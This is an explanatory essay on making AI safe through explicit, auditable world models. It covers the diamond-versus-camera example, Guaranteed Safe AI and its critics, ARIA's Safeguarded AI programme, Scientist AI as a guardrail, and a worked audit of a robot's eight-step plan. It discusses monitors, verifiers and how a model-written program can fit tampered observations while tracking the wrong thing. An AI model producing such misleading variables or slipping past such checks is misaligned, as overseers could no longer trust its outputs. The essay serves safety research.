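If nobody tampered with the camera in the recordings, both lines could pass every test. The first line has a misleading name because it tracks the picture instead of the diamond. A language model that writes a program to fit camera recordings could easily produce such a line.

This is still an improvement because a person who reads the first line can see the mistake before any tampering occurs. The mistake is much harder to spot in a program with thousands of lines, or one whose most useful variables don't match any human concept. The center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the central difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Explicit variables make that mapping easier to check, but they don't guarantee that it's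 correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on a world model that people can trust. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

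The paper ranks world models by how much safety they could provide. Black-box neural simulators are at level 1, models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law are at level 4. Level 5 uses no world model because the proof covers every possible world. Programs written by a language model could reach level 3 if experts checked them thoroughly.

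The proof applies to the model, so it's only as reliable as the model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal just moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time identifying specific threats. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers could verify the Perseverance Mars lander's software, for example, but that didn't prove the lander would land safely.

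Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can support a proof without being exact, as long as it includes everything that might really happen. Suppose the ball in the box starts at 3, and we know only that its speed is between 1.5 and 2.2 units per step. After three steps, the ball must be between 7.5 and 9.6, so it can't have hit the wall at 10. After four steps, the range would be 9 to 11.8 without the wall, so we can no longer tell whether the ball has hit it.

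The example also shows that the range grows with each step, so the proof soon stops being useful. Ammann proposes verifying short periods, monitoring the system as it runs, and switching to a cautious backup if observations don't match the model. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic calls monitoring an excellent idea but says we wouldn't need it if we really had a guarantee. That seems too strong, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful when monitoring checks them. But the critic is right that the word "guaranteed" implies more than a conditional guarantee.

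The British research agency ARIA is funding work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025, it cancelled its plan to fund a team to train specialized AI systems for the purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway.

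Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will end in 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity, which is a sensible place to start because software is much easier to model exactly than hospitals or economies.

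Under the new plan, AI is also expected to produce far more proofs than people can read, so people would have to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions, including whether a variable like `diamond_present` means what its name suggests.

### World models without agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Developers could also use the system as a guardrail for AI agents.

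Dalrymple and colleagues describe a method that could produce such a world model. It estimates

*P*(*T* | *D*),

the probability of each theory *T* given the data *D*. Keeping several theories matters because a single one may be confidently wrong. If one theory says that a plan is safe and another, equally likely theory says that it's dangerous, the system should report the disagreement. Exact calculation is usually impossible, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate it. The developers could favour theories that people can inspect, for instance by requiring that each one survive translation into ordinary language and back.

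An objection from Hatfield-Dodds's talk also applies here. Someone could turn a question-answering system into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action would be best, sends the answer to a robot, and repeats. Scientist AI might still be useful as a guardrail, but its developers would have to control who could connect it to which systems.

In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes a standalone world model written in a language people can read. A powerful compression process would search for the shortest description of a large, varied dataset, with length measured in a language such as Python. Ruthenis argues that the result would be readable because the world is layered (for example, cells make up organs and organs make up bodies), and a short description would use those layers. An opaque neural network would be a long description because each parameter adds to the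 length.

The argument depends on how well the world's structure matches concepts that people can learn. Very short programs can also be hard to read, as Ruthenis acknowledges. In the comments on the agenda, readers raise four other objections:

- **Choosing what to learn.** There are endless facts about the world, and one reader thinks only an agent with goals could decide which are worth learning. Ruthenis replies that people could make that choice through the dataset and their questions.
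- **Difficulty.** Another reader says the plan needs a revolution in program induction, the automatic writing of programs from examples. Ruthenis hopes that a different mathematical approach will make the problem easier.
- **Misuse.** A better predictor could make agents more capable. Ruthenis agrees and plans to share the most dangerous ideas only with trusted people.
- **Simulated agents.** An accurate model of the world would have to model the people and AI systems in it, and some of them might try to influence whoever runs the simulation. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data, for example by modelling only biology. The reader doubts that this is possible, since agents influence almost everything we observe.

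The second objection is the most immediate. In the 2025 agenda, Ruthenis considered the theory for learning abstractions well developed, but hadn't yet formalized how to recognize a known object in a new form. Work on dividing raw data into useful examples had barely begun. Ruthenis still lists the agenda as current work in an online profile and asks for funding there. The much less ambitious programs that language models write for small games already work.

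### Auditing an eight-step plan

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward. It searches an explicit simulator and chooses an eight-step route through a swing door. A longer route avoids the door. At step 6 the robot will push the door open, which could injure somebody standing behind it.

The auditor first checks the log to see why the robot chose the short route. That route scored higher because it was faster and the simulator predicted a clear doorway. The auditor changes that prediction to "somebody behind the door" and reruns the search. If the robot now takes the longer route, its choice depended on the prediction.

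Next, the auditor reads the code that sets `doorway_clear` and finds that it uses only the robot's own camera, so the variable covers only the near side of the door. The hospital could add a sensor on the far side, or the simulator could treat that side as unknown and allow for someone being there.

The auditor also needs to know how much to trust the whole forecast. Suppose the simulator predicts each step correctly 95% of the time in tests. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that the first *n* predictions are all correct is 0.95ⁿ.

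| Steps | Chance that every prediction is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 8 | 66% |

If each step of a forecast has a 95% chance of being right, about a third of eight-step forecasts will contain at least one error. Each step would have to be right 99.4% of the time for the whole forecast to be right 95% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation to show how far to trust a proof. If a model has at most a 5% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for eight steps has at least a 66% chance of being safe in reality. The true chance may be higher because many errors are harmless.

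Errors often aren't independent. If the robot has the wrong value for its load's weight, it may mispredict every step of some trips and none of the others. If all errors were grouped this way, 95% of forecasts would be completely correct. If no forecast contained more than one error, only 60% would be. The auditor therefore has to test whole eight-step forecasts as well as single steps.

The robot can also stop after step 5, update its state from its sensors and predict step 6 again. The prediction about the door is then only one step ahead, so errors from the earlier steps no longer build up. A monitor can compare each prediction with what the sensors show and stop the robot if they disagree. But if the only sensor is the robot's camera, neither the new prediction nor the monitor will reveal a person behind the door.
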